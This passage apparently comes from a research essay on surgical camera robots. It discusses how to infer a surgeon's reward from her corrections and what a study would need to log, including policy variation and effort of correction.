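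Reinforcement learning can train a camera robot without demonstrations. According to the review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, such robots learn to keep the target centred in the picture and avoid hitting the instruments. They still have difficulty with smoke and sudden bleeding. Centring the target is a reasonable goal for many surgeons, but it would be wrong for one who prefers a steady camera.

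None of the surgical systems described here infers the surgeon's reward by treating the surgeon's actions as responses to the robot. Wagner and colleagues' robot comes closest, because its later training data came from operations in which a robot was acting and the surgeon could overrule it. But its learning algorithm did not model how the surgeon's choices depended on what he expected the camera to do.

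### What a surgical study would have to log

A study that tried to infer the surgeon's reward in this way would need more than video and instrument positions.

| What to log | What it helps to distinguish |
|---|---|
| The robot's software version, its action and the probabilities of its other options | A change in the surgeon from a change in the robot |
| What the team told the surgeon about the robot, and how often she had used that version | Dislike of an action from distrust of the robot |
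| When each image reached the screen and when her hand moved | A response to the robot from a choice she had already made |
| Where she was looking | Something she ignored from something she did not see |
| Moments when she could have acted but waited | A rare choice from a rare opportunity |
| Each correction, with the view before and after it and the effort it took | A good view from one that was not worth correcting |
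| The step of the operation and the condition of the tissue | A difficult patient from an unhelpful robot |

How often a surgeon corrects the robot depends partly on the effort of correcting it, which is easy to overlook. Suppose she corrects a view 27% of the time. With η = 1, correcting it is then worth 1 point less to her than leaving it. If a correction takes 1 point of effort, the corrected view is worth no more to her than the original. If it takes 3 points, the corrected view is worth 2 points more. Wagner and colleagues' robot let surgeons take over by hand or by touch display. If one takes less effort than the other, a study could compare how often surgeons correct the same view with each.

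Her expectations are the hardest thing to record. The team could pause during practice on a model and ask how likely she thinks the robot is to keep hold of the tissue for the next minute. In the traction example, this would measure q, which the observer otherwise has to guess from her previous experience. Such questions might make her think about the robot more than usual, so the team should leave them out of some sessions.

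The robot's policy would also have to vary, because of Bergerault and colleagues' result about fixed policies. Wagner and colleagues' recordings already contain some variation, since the same surgeon did the same operation with a human assistant, two types of robot arm and several versions of the software. But the versions came one after another, so the effect of each is mixed up with the surgeon's growing experience. A new study could avoid this by choosing several camera policies that the hospital considers safe, announcing each one and changing their order from surgeon to surgeon.

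That experiment had 10 to 22 switches to manual control per operation, so collecting 100 corrections under one policy would take roughly five to ten operations. Repeating this for several surgeons and several policies would soon require hundreds of operations, so most of the work would have to use models or simulators before anyone tried the robot with patients.

The study should also keep one camera policy out of the training data. After inferring each surgeon's reward from recordings of her work with the other policies, the researchers could predict how often she would cut, wait or take over under the held-out policy, and then test the predictions by having her work with it. For comparison, they should also make these predictions with single-agent IRL fitted to the same recordings.
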